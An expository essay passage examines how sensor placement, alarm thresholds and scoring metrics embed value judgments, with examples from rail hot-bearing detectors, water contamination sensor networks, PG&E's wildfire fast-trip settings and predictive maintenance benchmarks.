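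Federal agencies have so far mostly studied the problem and given advice. In a July 2024 safety advisory, the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) recounts that its advisory committee took up trackside detectors in April 2023. That August, the agency published concerns about Norfolk Southern's use of hot bearing detectors and recommended improvements in how the railroad monitors and responds to their readings.

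Congress has considered going further. In February 2026, senators from both parties introduced the third version of a Railway Safety Act since the derailment, this time requiring trackside detectors, according to *Senators introduce new version of Railway Safety Act* (2026). BLET (2026), a union of train crews, reported that the House transportation committee later voted 55 to 11 to add the act to a larger transport bill. FreightWaves' *AAR slams "hypocrisy" as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included* reports that railroads and other businesses object to the measure, claiming it would cost them billions and raise consumer prices.

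The bill would require detectors to be an average of 15 miles apart, compared with a commonly cited figure of 25, according to the summary *Railroad Safety Enhancement Act of 2026* (2026). Because this is an average, the bill would still allow the same pair of gaps that Norfolk Southern had around Salem. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Railway Safety Act of 2026* (2026) adds that detectors would be closer together near dense urban areas. That would protect more people per detector but do less for towns the size of East Palestine.

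### Placement as a formal problem

Water utilities face a similar choice when they install sensors to detect contamination. They cannot afford one at every junction, so they have to pick a few sites. Engineers usually start with a list of possible contamination events and simulate how each would spread through the pipes. For any set of sites, they can then calculate:

expected damage = sum over all events of (probability of the event × damage done before the first sensor detects it)

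Software can search for the set of sites that minimizes this total, but someone first has to decide what counts as damage.

Suppose a utility can afford one sensor. At site A, it would catch 80% of events, each of which affects 50 people. At site B, it would catch the other 20%, each of which affects 400. If the utility wants the highest detection rate, it should choose A, by 80% to 20%. If it wants to protect as many people as possible, and detection comes early enough to protect everyone, the calculation is:

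- site A: 0.8 × 50 = 40 people protected per event, on average
- site B: 0.2 × 400 = 80 people protected per event, on average

B is twice as good on this measure, and it remains better as long as each event there affects more than 200 people. But suppose the events at A always affect the same 50 people, who live at the end of one old pipe, and those at B the same 400. Without a sensor, each person near A is harmed in 80% of events and each person near B in only 20%. A utility that wants to help the people at greatest risk should choose A.

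Even when everyone agrees on what counts as damage, the way engineers state the objective can affect the result. Hart, Murray and Phillips compare two objectives for water networks, minimising the damage and maximising the reduction in damage relative to having no sensors. An exact solution to one is also an exact solution to the other. But large networks often require approximate methods, and the same quality of approximation can mean different things for the two objectives.

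Suppose an event would affect 1,000 people without sensors and 100 with the best possible layout, a reduction of 900. A method that guarantees at least 90% of the best reduction might protect only 810 people, leaving 190 affected. A method that guarantees damage no more than 10% above the minimum would leave at most 110 affected. Both guarantees could be described as "within 10% of the best", but the first allows 80 more people to be affected.

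### The Battle of the Water Sensor Networks

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, concern grew that terrorists might poison water supplies. Researchers developed many algorithms for placing sensors, but knew little about how these compared with each other or with human designers. A competition was held in Cincinnati in August 2006 to compare them. *The Battle of the Water Sensor Networks (BWSN)* (Ostfeld, Uber and colleagues, 2008) describes how fifteen teams of researchers and practising engineers placed first five and then twenty sensors in computer models of two real water systems, which the organisers had disguised. The smaller model had 126 nodes, or points in the network, and the larger had 12,523.

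In the basic version of the task, a contaminant enters at one randomly chosen node for two hours. The sensors detect any trace of it at once, and the utility immediately stops all further exposure. The organisers scored each design on the average time to detection, the average number of people affected before detection, the average volume of contaminated water consumed before detection, and the share of events detected. These are the scores of four of the fourteen designs that placed five sensors in the smaller network:

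| Design | Minutes to detection | People affected | Gallons consumed | Events detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trachtman | 391 | 142 | 2,504 | 23.7% |
| Berry's team | 542 | 140 | 2,459 | 60.9% |
| Krause's team | 842 | 181 | 3,992 | 75.6% |
| Dorini's team | 1,068 | 258 | 7,983 | 80.1% |

A utility that chose the best design on one measure could get the worst on another. Trachtman's design was the fastest of the fourteen but detected the fewest events, while the design from Dorini's team detected the most but was the slowest. The design from Berry's team scored best for people affected and water consumed, but came seventh for speed and tenth for detection.

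Part of this conflict comes from the scoring. The first three averages cover only the events that a design detects, so they leave out the people harmed in undetected events. Suppose one design detects an event after 10 people have fallen ill but misses another that affects 1,000, giving it an average of 10. A second design detects both events, after 10 and 200 people have fallen ill, giving it an average of 105. The second design looks much worse, although it protects 800 more people. In the competition, Trachtman's average of 142 people covers less than a quarter of the events. Krause's team raised this objection at the time.

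The organisers excluded undetected events from the speed score because each would have counted as a very long delay, even if the contaminant stayed in a few pipes at the edge of the network. An optimiser would then have put sensors far from the centre to avoid missing anything, which is the opposite of what an engineer trying to detect contamination quickly would do. Ostfeld and colleagues accept that this reason does not apply to the score for the number of people affected, because a small leak of contaminant harms few people however long the simulation runs. They write that including undetected events in that score would be desirable, but they left them out to keep the experiment clean.

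The number of people affected also depends on assumptions about who drinks the water. The model assumes that everyone weighs 70 kg, so it underestimates a child's dose per kilogram. It estimates the population at each node by dividing water use by 300 litres per person per day, so a laundry that uses 30,000 litres a day would count as 100 residents. The organisers also assumed that every node was equally likely to be attacked and equally in need of protection. They recommend that future work prioritise areas where the threat or the need is greater. Someone would then have to decide, for example, how much more protection a hospital should get than a street of houses.

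Ostfeld and colleagues counted each team's nondominated designs, those that no rival beats on every objective, but did not declare a winner. They compared designs on two objectives at a time, pairing the share of events detected with speed, people affected and water consumed in turn. Krause's team had the most nondominated designs, with 26 across all versions of the task. The organisers do not claim that this way of comparing designs is better than the alternatives.

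The test can still settle some disputes. Trachtman relied on engineering judgement about factors such as population, water pressure and important customers. With five sensors in the larger network, his design took an average of 1,759 minutes to detect an event, compared with 789 for the design from Berry's team. It detected 12.6% of events, compared with 25.9%, and the contaminant affected 4,968 people, compared with 1,515. More contaminated water was also consumed, so a utility would have no reason to prefer his design on these measures, however it weighted them. Krause's team chose the same five sites as Berry's, using a different method. The organisers concluded that engineers need quantitative analysis as well as judgement and intuition.

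Choosing between two designs requires a value judgment when neither is better on every measure. In the same task, Wu and Walski's design detected 31.0% of events, compared with 25.9% for the design by Berry's team, but it let the contaminant affect 2,590 people on average. Adding sensors doesn't remove the choice. With twenty sensors in the smaller network, Wu and Walski's design detected 90.1% of events with an average of 142 people affected, while the Berry team's detected 77.0% with an average of 68.

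### One thermostat for many rooms

An office where one thermostat controls many rooms has the one-sensor version of this problem. Suppose the thermostat is in a meeting room. When twelve people meet there, their body heat warms the room, the heating shuts off across the floor, and people in the other rooms get cold. If someone opens the meeting-room window in January, the heating comes on and the other rooms get too hot.

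Some systems have their temperature sensor in the return-air duct instead, where a fan draws air back from all the rooms. The sensor then measures a mixture in which each room counts according to how much air it contributes. Suppose 70% of the air comes from an open-plan area at 23 °C, 20% from meeting rooms at 22 °C, and 10% from a corner office at 17 °C:

0.7 × 23 + 0.2 × 22 + 0.1 × 17 = 22.2 °C

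With a setpoint of 22 °C, the controller leaves the heating off. If the other rooms stay the same, the corner office would have to fall below 15 °C before the heating came on. Each room's influence on the heating depends on its airflow, not the number of people in it, so a small, crowded room that contributes little air has little influence, even if many people in it are uncomfortable.

Moving the thermostat into the corner office has the same drawback as controlling by the lowest reading. If every room warms by the same amount, heating that office to 22 °C would bring the open-plan area to 28 °C. The manager would have to decide how cold the corner office may get before everyone else must put up with more heat.

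## Setting thresholds: what an alarm level says about the cost of errors

The lowest temperature the manager will accept in the corner office is a threshold, as was Norfolk Southern's alarm at 200 °F above the air temperature. Moving a threshold trades false alarms against missed failures, so whoever chooses it has to judge how bad each kind of error is. If a model can estimate the probability of failure, a short calculation converts that judgment into a threshold. The same calculation, run backwards, shows what judgment would justify an existing threshold.

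### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a model estimates that a machine has a probability p of failing soon, and a maintenance manager has to decide whether to send a technician. In the simplest case, correct decisions cost nothing. Sending the technician wastes the cost of a false alarm, C_false, if the machine is sound, which has a probability of 1 − p. Waiting incurs the cost of a missed failure, C_miss, with probability p. The expected costs are:

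- send: (1 − p) × C_false
- wait: p × C_miss

Sending is cheaper when the first figure is smaller than the second. Rearranging gives the rule:

act when p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

*A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (Dhande, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models on synthetic data for 10,000 computer-controlled machine tools. It assumed that a missed failure costs $25,000 and a false alarm $500. The alarm threshold is therefore a failure probability of 500 ÷ 25,500, or about 2%, so a manager should send a technician even to a machine with a 97% chance of being fine.

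In practice, a justified repair costs money too. Dhande and colleagues put it at $5,000, so catching a failure saves $20,000 instead of $25,000. The rule becomes:

act when p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss − C_repair)

This raises the threshold slightly, to 500 ÷ 20,500, or about 2.4%. If a planned repair cost as much as a breakdown, the threshold would be 100%, and the manager might as well let the machine run until it broke.

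The $25,000 covers the factory's own losses from stopped production, emergency labour and rushed parts. Suppose a failure can also injure people in the street outside, and somebody values the average harm at $225,000 per failure. A miss now costs $250,000, and the threshold falls to about 0.2%, with or without the cost of the repair. If a machine has a 1% chance of failing, waiting has an expected cost to the factory of $250, compared with $495 for a probably needless visit. Including the harm to passers-by raises the expected cost of waiting to $2,500. The threshold fell because the calculation now counts other people's losses, while the sensor and the model stayed the same.

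The factory might include the passers-by out of concern for them, or because a court would make it pay. If neither applies, software that minimises the factory's costs will set the higher threshold, and an engineer who checks the arithmetic will find no mistake. Uncertainty about the factory's own costs matters less in this example. Dhande and colleagues report that a breakdown typically costs 20 to 100 times as much as preventive maintenance. If the same range applied to the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, the threshold would lie between about 1% and 5%.

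Even with the longer list, the rule adds up everyone's losses, so it treats a dollar the factory spends on an inspection as equal to a dollar's worth of injury to a stranger. Someone who thinks the factory has no right to impose the risk could instead set a limit on the danger to passers-by and let the factory minimise its costs within it.

### From a threshold back to costs

In the simplest case, a threshold t is the best choice only if:

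C_miss ÷ C_false = (1 − t) ÷ t

A threshold of 0.5 implies that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 0.2 implies that a miss is four times as bad. At 0.02 the ratio is 49, and at 0.002 it is 499. Software often uses 0.5 by default. An engineer who keeps that default may never have thought about costs, but the system will treat a $25,000 breakdown as no worse than a $500 inspection.

This method finds the costs that would justify a threshold, which may differ from what anyone believes. It also requires real probabilities, which a model's scores may not be. Dhande and colleagues trained one of their models to give the few failing machines as much total influence as the many sound ones, which multiplies its estimated odds of failure by about 29. The model raises an alarm when its score passes 0.5. If it is otherwise accurate, that score corresponds to a real probability of about 3.3%,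 so the threshold implies that a miss is about 29 times as bad as a false alarm. An auditor who read the score as a real probability would infer that the two errors were given equal costs, and might wrongly accuse the engineers of ignoring breakdowns.

For a threshold in physical units, such as a bearing temperature, the auditor first has to find out how often equipment fails at that reading.

### Base rates and ignored alarms

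Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar research in the 1950s, separates two properties of an alarm. One is how well the detector distinguishes trouble from normal conditions, which better sensors can improve. The other is how much evidence the operator requires before acting. The best threshold for acting depends on how serious each kind of error is and how common trouble is (the base rate).

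The odds of failure after a reading equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by how much likelier that reading is from a failing machine than from a sound one. The manager should therefore act when the reading is likelier from a failing machine by at least this factor:

(C_false ÷ C_miss) × (number of sound machines ÷ number of failing machines)

In the benchmark, 3.3% of machines fail, so the factor is 1/50 × 967/33, or about 0.6. Because this is less than 1, the manager should send a technician even when the reading slightly suggests that the machine is sound. The base rate alone is above the 2% threshold. Without sensors, inspecting all 2,000 machines in the test group would cost about $1.3 million, including repairs to the 66 that were failing, while doing nothing would cost $1.65 million. The sensors are useful mainly for finding machines that technicians can safely leave alone. If only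 one machine in 1,000 failed, the factor would be about 20, and the manager would need strong evidence before sending anyone.

The base rate also determines what share of alarms are false. One model in the benchmark caught about 59 of the 66 failures and wrongly flagged about 193 of the 1,934 sound machines, so roughly a quarter of its alarms were real. If a company used an equally good detector on 100,000 machines of which 100 were failing, it would get about 90 real alarms and nearly 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of alarms would be real. That is below the 2% threshold, which counts only the factory's costs, so by that threshold a technician should ignore an alarm that comes with no other evidence. But it is above the 0.2% threshold, which also counts harm to people in the street, and by that one the technician should respond.

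People respond to a smaller share of alarms when most are false. In a laboratory experiment published in 1995, the psychologists James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found that most participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. This can make a more sensitive alarm less protective. Suppose a strict setting produces 70 real alarms and 70 false ones. If the staff respond to half of them at random, they deal with 35 failures. A sensitive setting produces 90 real alarms and 810 false ones, so the staff respond to a tenth and deal with only nine failures.

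Operators who check other evidence before ignoring an alarm will do better than this. Still, the benchmark's $500 for a false alarm covers the wasted visit but not the harm of making people less likely to respond to the next alarm. Including that harm would raise the threshold, unless the company hired more people to handle the alarms. A lower alarm level on the railroad would likewise have sent more alerts to the lone analyst who missed the one before the East Palestine derailment.

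### Fast-trip settings on California power lines

Equipment that acts automatically on its alarms keeps responding to them, but other people bear the consequences of every false one. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern and central California, has accepted this tradeoff on a large scale. One of its transmission lines started the Camp Fire of 2018, which killed 85 people.

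When a branch falls across a local power line, a protective device cuts the power. Normally the device waits a moment so that a fuse closer to the fault can isolate it and only a few houses lose power. During the wait, sparks can set dry grass alight. PG&E's Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings, first tried in 2021, shorten the wait, so more customers lose power. The settings cut the power within a tenth of a second, according to PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026).

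The consultancy Filsinger Energy Partners monitors PG&E under an order from the state's utility regulator. Its *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) says that the settings now cover 46,000 miles of line and about 2 million customers. Much of the report's information comes from PG&E, and Filsinger generally did not confirm it independently.

PG&E decides once a day, for each stretch of line, whether the fire risk is high enough to switch the settings on. Once on, the settings stay on for 24 hours. PG&E rates fire danger from R1 to R5 with its Fire Potential Index, which it has described in its wildfire plans as a machine-learning model trained on past fires. A learned model therefore helps determine when customers face the extra outages, although engineers chose the settings that the devices on the line follow.

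When PG&E measures its results, it counts R3 and above as the dangerous range. Filsinger, writing officially as the Independent Safety Monitor (2025), gives the reason. PG&E modelled 2,437 past fires larger than 100 acres, and those in R3 conditions or worse accounted for 95% of the area burned and all the deaths and destroyed buildings. This is good evidence that a cut-off at R3 would miss few disasters. To choose a threshold, PG&E also needs to know how many R3 days pass without a fire, because customers bear the risk of outages on those days as well.

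Before 2025, once the danger first triggered the settings on many inland lines, PG&E left them on for the rest of the peak season. It now turns them on and off as conditions change. PG&E moved to a "peak season posture" on 12 May, bringing the criteria for turning on the settings into line with elevated wildfire risk, according to the June issue of its *EPSS Monthly Outages Report* (2026).

Switching settings with the weather follows the cost rule. A spark on wet ground rarely spreads, so a missed fault does little harm and the device can wait. In very dry conditions a miss may kill people, which justifies a lower threshold for cutting power. PG&E is taking this further in 2026 with a pilot on 930 miles of line, where devices trip with no deliberate delay when the index reaches R4 and other conditions are met. It had found about 4.5 times as many ignitions in such weather when delays were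 longer than 60 milliseconds. That comparison rests on only 20 ignitions, 11 of them with the longer delays, so it is better evidence for a trial than for a general change.

The settings also miss some faults. The Independent Safety Monitor reports that 71 of 171 ignitions in high-risk areas in 2023 and 2024 happened on circuits with the settings on. In 39 of those 71, the fault current was relatively low, and more than half of these low-current faults tripped no device. PG&E is responding by lowering the current at which some devices trip, which will probably catch more of these faults but may cause more needless outages.

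### Fires avoided and outages caused

PG&E counted 57 reportable ignitions in high fire-threat districts in 2025, the fewest on record and about 58% below the average for the three years before it fully introduced the settings. PG&E mainly credits the settings and its planned shutoffs before dangerous weather, but it also buried lines and cleared trees over the same period. On lines with the settings, in conditions of R3 or worse, the ignition rate was 69% lower than in 2018–2020. In a fact sheet for customers, PG&E (2025) gave the previous year's reduction as 65%.

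The narrower comparison allows for weather, but it probably still overstates the effect of the settings. Filsinger reports that the ignition rate in dangerous conditions fell steadily across the high-threat districts from 2017 through 2022 and has stayed near its low since. So the rate was already falling before PG&E first tried the settings.

The drawbacks are easier to observe. The Independent Safety Monitor counted 1,186 outages on lines with the settings on in the first seven months of 2025, compared with an average of 934 for the same months of 2022 to 2024. It attributes the increase to dangerous weather earlier in the year. According to Filsinger, the number has been fairly stable across full years. In 2025 these outages left the average affected customer without power for 137 minutes, within PG&E's target of 165.

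PG&E could not find the cause of 31.9% of the outages. It suspects that many came from branches or birds that were gone by the time a crew arrived. This makes false alarms hard to count. Even when the crew finds a branch, nobody can tell whether it would have started a fire.

PG&E does make that judgement for a related system, which detects fallen wires. The system caused 217 outages in 2025, and after investigating, PG&E concluded that 45 of them had probably prevented an ignition. On these figures, anyone who thinks those 45 outages justified the other 172 must consider an ignition at least 3.8 times as bad as an outage. The ratio implied by the trip setting is probably higher, because the least certain trips are less likely to prevent a fire than the average trip.

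PG&E also put dollar values on both kinds of loss when it assessed a separate programme of sensors that find faulty equipment. It valued 12 million minutes of avoided customer outages at $37.6 million, or about $3.13 a minute. At that rate, an average fast-trip outage of 137 minutes costs about $430 per customer. PG&E valued 17 avoided ignitions at between $9.3 million and $17.7 million, or roughly $0.5 million to $1 million each. Preventing one ignition would then be worth as much as sparing 1,300 to 2,400 customers an average fast-trip outage.

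Those prices would justify few large outages. A trip that cuts off 1,000 customers costs about $430,000, whether or not the fault would have started a fire. To justify that cost, the chance of a fire would have to exceed roughly 40% at the higher value for an ignition and nearly 80% at the lower one. But PG&E based the ignition values on financial losses simulated for the weather on the day it found each fault, and losses on a mild day are a poor guide to losses on days when the fast-trip settings are on. The result also depends on how much weight the company gives to a small chance of another Camp Fire. PG&E considers it too early to calculate benefit-cost ratios for the sensors.

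The benefits and harms fall on somewhat different people. Households on rural lines get much of the protection from fire but also most of the outages. People in distant towns avoid smoke and PG&E avoids damage claims, and neither loses power. Among households on the lines, a two-hour outage may only inconvenience one but stop a breathing machine in another.

PG&E has tried to make each outage less harmful. It has installed more switches that confine an outage to a shorter stretch of line, and in 2025 it gave more than 3,700 portable or permanent batteries to customers at risk from these outages or its planned shutoffs. It also tested a tool that lets crews restore power without first patrolling the line when conditions such as rain have reduced the danger. In the 11 cases where the tool helped, two outages ended within five minutes and the other nine averaged 21 minutes. Under the cost rule,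 less harmful outages justify a lower threshold, so PG&E could use these improvements either to leave customers better off or to make the settings more sensitive.

### Who counts the customers without power

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates PG&E, has required monthly reports on the outages since November 2021. It wants PG&E to count the schools, hospitals and customers with medical needs that each outage affects, as well as customers who need electricity to pump well water. In the August issue of the *EPSS Monthly Outages Report* (2026), PG&E explains that it lacks data on most well users. It can count only those who documented their reliance on a well when they obtained a rebate for a generator, so the figures omit everyone else's loss of water. This omission makes a false trip look less harmful than it is and favours settings that cut the power more readily,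 whereas leaving out the passers-by in the factory example made the threshold too high.

The CPUC also asked what PG&E was doing to restore power within 60 minutes. PG&E replied that its target had been to respond to an outage within 60 minutes, which a crew can do before power is restored.

Energy Safety, the state's wildfire-safety office, has also pressed for better evidence. It asks for a monthly estimate of the ignitions that the settings prevent, with the method behind it, but PG&E gives none in the covering documents of the June and August issues. In November 2024, Energy Safety (2024) told the company to improve, in its plan for 2026 to 2028, its evaluation of how the settings affect safety. Energy Safety (2026) approved that plan in February.

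Local governments and advocacy groups brought customers' objections to the CPUC when PG&E and two other utilities proposed a new annual report on outages. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting Unified Investor-Owned Utility Customer Reliability Report* (2026) notes that the draft did not list fast-trip outages as a separate category. A group of counties and local power suppliers wanted the utilities to analyse these outages separately, as did the Center for Accessible Technology, a disability organisation. The CPUC agreed, and the utilities must now record for each outage whether fast-trip settings were on and how many medically vulnerable customers lost power.

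The local governments also challenged the draft's thresholds. The utilities proposed to count customers who had at least five interruptions and customers who had a long one, defined as eight hours. The local governments called the eight-hour level arbitrary and questioned the choice of five. A household that lost power four times in a year, for 137 minutes each time, would spend more than nine hours without it but reach neither threshold if the utilities judged each outage separately.

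The CPUC kept both measures but added the average frequency and length of outages, which utilities must let readers sort by income and by rural or urban location. From 2027, utilities must also explain how their fast-trip settings have changed over time and whether the changes contributed to outages on lines that lose power repeatedly.

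## Failure records and accuracy scores in predictive maintenance

PG&E's crews found no cause for nearly a third of the fast-trip outages, so nobody can say whether those trips were needed. Companies that train predictive maintenance models have a similar problem. These models learn from past sensor readings labeled "failing" or "healthy". Engineers have to infer the labels from repair logs because no sensor measures them. The logs depend on what technicians noticed, what they wrote down and which machines they were told to service.

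### What repair logs record

*Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) builds labels from 16,316 work orders, the records that technicians keep of each job. Its software joins the first description of a fault to the failure code and to later notes, which may name the broken part when the first description doesn't. *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance* (Dimidov, Hawlader and colleagues, 2025) lists errors found in logs, including typos, missing fields, near-duplicate entries and wrong dates. It reports that language models clean up generic errors well but have trouble with errors that take knowledge of the trade to spot. A wrong date can put labels on the wrong data. If a clerk records a failure as two weeks later than it happened, and the engineer labels the ten days before each recorded failure as "failing", the label will fall on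 readings from the repaired machine.

Even when a maintenance log is clean, someone has to decide which stoppages count as failures. *KPI Extraction from Maintenance Work Orders* (2023) describes software that sorts each stoppage into "failure" or "non-failure". It cites published rates of 2.60 and 8.27 failures a year for wind turbines, but these come from different datasets, so the gap doesn't show how much the definition matters. If a technician restarts a turbine by pressing a reset button, an engineer could label that stoppage either way. The label determines whether the model learns to predict all stoppages that lose electricity sales or only those caused by broken parts.

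Past maintenance also affects which machines fail. Suppose technicians grease noisy pumps every week, so noisy pumps rarely fail. A model trained on the log may learn that noise is a sign of health. Its predictions will be accurate until a manager relies on them and stops sending technicians to the noisy pumps.

### Parts replaced before they fail

When a technician replaces a part before it fails, the maintenance record doesn't show when it would have failed. Statisticians call such a record censored. According to *SurvCF(t)* (2026), most maintenance datasets are heavily censored and contain few records of machines that ran until they failed.

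A hypothetical factory replaces any pump still working after 12 months. Of ten pumps, two fail at 6 months, two fail at 10 months and six reach 12 months. The four known lifetimes average 8 months, but all ten pumps run for an average of 10.4 months, and the six replaced pumps would have lasted longer. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) warns that learning only from complete lifetimes can lead a company to replace machines too often. Replacing the factory's pumps sooner would also hide more of the long lifetimes.

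The same work corrects the bias with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each replaced pump as a survivor up to the day it was replaced. At 6 months, 8 of 10 pumps survive, and at 10 months, 6 of the remaining 8 do:

share surviving 12 months = 8/10 × 6/8 = 60%

This works if the factory replaces pumps by the calendar. If technicians instead replace the pumps that sound worst, the estimator will overstate how long pumps last. It also can't estimate how many pumps would survive a thirteenth month. To find out, the factory would have to leave some pumps running and accept a few breakdowns, which may harm people who gain nothing from the better data.

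### When an alarm counts as correct

Hamaide, Joassin and colleagues (2022), in *A two-level machine learning framework for predictive maintenance*, had to make these choices with data on very few failures. They studied 39 condensers of a type that spins at 7,500 revolutions per minute inside a particle accelerator. Eleven had failed or badly deteriorated, and technicians had replaced the other 28 before that point.

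The framework's first level uses a model to turn readings of vibration, torque and other quantities into one health indicator, and its second level sounds an alarm when the indicator crosses a threshold. Nobody knew when each condenser had begun to deteriorate, so for one kind of model, a classifier, the team labelled the last 3, 5, 7 or 10 days before a failure as faulty and all earlier readings as healthy. They labelled the 28 replaced condensers as healthy throughout.

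The team scored only the first alarm on each condenser. They counted it as correct if it came within 15 days before the failure, and as false if it came earlier. If technicians had replaced a condenser preventively, the team counted any alarm on it as false.

The 15-day limit favors models that let the operator use up nearly all of a part's life. An alarm 16 days ahead counts as false, and the failure counts as undetected, although a manager could wait a day before acting. If a spare takes three weeks to arrive, every alarm early enough to prevent a stoppage counts as false. An alarm an hour before the failure gets full credit, so the team added a "business score" for timing, which is highest at 7 days and falls to zero at 0 and 15 days.

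The rule for replaced condensers rewards a model for raising no alarm about them. That makes sense if technicians replaced a condenser on schedule with months of life left, but if they replaced it because it was wearing out, the rule penalises a correct alarm. The training labels also mark this wear as healthy, so the model may learn to miss the kind of wear that technicians are good at spotting. That becomes dangerous if the company starts relying on the model instead of the technicians.

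The choice of weights decided which model won. The classifier trained with the 10-day label caught 9 of the 11 failures and raised 2 false alarms. Another model learned a wear score that stays at zero until ten days before a failure and then rises. It caught 10 failures and had the best business score, but raised 6 false alarms. In its overall score, the team weighted avoiding false alarms more heavily than catching failures, so the classifier won by 0.883 to 0.837. With equal weights, the wear-score model would have won by about 0.854 to 0.846.

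The wear-score model missed only one of the 11 condensers that failed, so at least five of its six false alarms were on condensers that technicians had replaced. Nobody knows whether those five alarms were wrong. Leaving them out would also rank this model first.

Changing how the second level smooths the classifier's output had a similar effect. A 48-hour average caught all 11 failures with three false alarms, while smoothing over about five days caught only six failures with no false alarms. A hospital using the accelerator to treat patients might prefer the 48-hour average, and a laboratory with a small maintenance budget might prefer the longer smoothing. With only 11 failures, one lucky alarm raises the detection rate by nine percentage points. Hamaide and colleagues decline to name a best method for general use.

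### F1 and the cost of a repair visit

Researchers usually score failure predictions with F1, which combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of failures caught:

F1 = 2 × failures caught ÷ (2 × failures caught + false alarms + failures missed)

For a given number of failures caught, an extra false alarm lowers F1 as much as an extra miss. Spiegel, Mueller and colleagues compared F1 with an explicit cost function in *Cost-Sensitive Learning for Predictive Maintenance* (2018), using six months of real data from 15,924 devices and costs that they call "realistic but artificial". In their example, a correct warning saves $44: $32 for handling the incident and $12 for six hours of downtime at $2 an hour. A false alarm costs $55, mostly for the technician's work.

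They tuned one model to maximise F1 and another to maximise savings, then tested both on a week in which 5,445 devices failed. The model with the better F1 lost money:

| Tuned for | F1 | Failures caught | Precision | Result compared with waiting for breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.573 | 80% | 45% | $107,404 lost |
| Savings | 0.422 | 32% | 64% | $21,483 saved |

Spiegel and colleagues got the same result when they varied how far ahead the models had to predict and added the value of parts replaced too soon. In all nine combinations, waiting for breakdowns was cheaper than using the model chosen by F1 but more expensive than using the model chosen by cost.

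But the cheaper model lets about 3,700 devices fail without warning, compared with about 1,070 for the model tuned for F1. Its savings depend on the assumption that downtime costs $2 an hour. If downtime cost users more than about $20 an hour, the model tuned for F1 would save more. A repair company that doesn't pay for its customers' lost time could leave it out of the calculation, much as the factory could leave out the passers-by.

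### Late and early predictions

Some models predict how much longer a machine will last, so their scores have to compare predictions that are too long with predictions that are too short. A widely used score comes from a 2008 competition in prognostics and health management (PHM), the field that forecasts failures. Saxena, Goebel and colleagues, in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, describe how they simulated jet engines that lose flow and efficiency at an exponential rate. The organisers' page, PHM Challenge (2008), defines the error d as predicted minus actual remaining life, measured in operating cycles. The penalties are:

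- late prediction (d above 0): exp(d ÷ 10) − 1
- early prediction (d below 0): exp(−d ÷ 13) − 1

The organisers added up the penalties for all engines, and the lowest total won. A prediction that is 20 cycles late adds 6.39, while one that is 20 cycles early adds 3.66, so the late penalty is about 1.75 times the early one. At 50 cycles the penalties are 147.4 and 45.8, a ratio of 3.2.

*Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of combat aircraft engines, explains that overestimating an engine's life can lead to failure in flight, while underestimating it only wastes parts and money. This justifies penalising lateness more, but not the numbers 10 and 13. In the competition, an engine's life ended when it reached a limit for safe operation, which the organisers compared to the wear bars on a car tyre. The danger of running 20 cycles past that limit therefore depends on how much margin it includes.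 The organisers deliberately disclosed nothing about the machine, so competitors couldn't judge what harm the penalty represented.

The exponential also determines how much one large error counts relative to many small ones. One engine with a prediction 50 cycles late adds as much to the score as 23 engines with predictions 20 cycles late. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2024) warns that the score is particularly sensitive to outliers and suggests also monitoring simpler error measures. A fleet manager concerned with how many aircraft are at risk might prefer the one large error.

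*Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset* (2014), by Ramasso and Saxena, covers 40 publications that used the simulated engines. The competition's score was the most common measure, used in ten of them. Ramasso and Saxena explain that it was the only measure that let researchers compare their results with the competition's. Researchers therefore adopted the score's particular judgment about lateness partly for convenience. *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) calls the score a "de facto standard" and prints the formula correctly, but wrongly explains that underestimates are late and receive the steeper penalty. An engineer who wrote software from that explanation would favour models that keep engines running too long.

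Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023), in *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*, propose to score the maintenance decisions instead of the predictions. Their metric M compares the long-run cost per operating cycle with what it would be if the company knew exactly when each part would fail:

M = (cost with the model − cost with perfect knowledge) ÷ cost with perfect knowledge

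The result depends on the rule that turns predictions into replacements. In a test on 20 simulated engines, with a breakdown costing ten times as much as a planned replacement, one neural network scored 1.62% with a simple rule and 4.76% with a more elaborate one. No engine failed under either rule. The elaborate rule replaced 13 engines ten cycles sooner, so the fleet ran for 4,200 cycles instead of 4,330. Perfect knowledge would have allowed 4,400. M correctly counts the lost cycles as waste. But one breakdown would have raised costs by about 45%, so a test on 20 engines provides little evidence about rare failures.

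M also depends on the price of a breakdown. If a breakdown costs ten times as much as a planned replacement, a rule that caused one extra breakdown but saved ten planned replacements would be roughly as good as the old rule. That trade-off may be acceptable for a factory pump, but an airline might prefer a fixed limit on failures.

### How the 2025 benchmark ranks its models

The benchmark of machine tools by Dhande and colleagues, with its fifty-to-one ratio between the costs of a miss and a false alarm, shows how far the score can change a ranking. The team, who work for the company Causify AI, wanted to know whether a causal model would save more than models that only look for correlations. They drew a diagram of how heat, power and strain lead to failure, calculated those quantities from the sensor readings and gave them to a learning algorithm. These are five of the eight models in the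 version of December 2025, tested on 2,000 machines of which 66 were failing:

| Model | Failures caught | False alarms | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1,650,000 |
| Logistic regression | 54 | 346 | 0.232 | $743,000 |
| Decision tree | 58 | 165 | 0.401 | $572,500 |
| Causal model | 58 | 5 | 0.899 | $492,500 |
| Engineering rules | 66 | 294 | 0.310 | $477,000 |

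Never raising an alarm is correct for 96.7% of machines but costs the most. The causal model has by far the best F1 score. The engineering rules raise an alarm when heat, power, strain or tool wear passes a tuned limit. They have a poor F1 score but catch every failure and cost the least.

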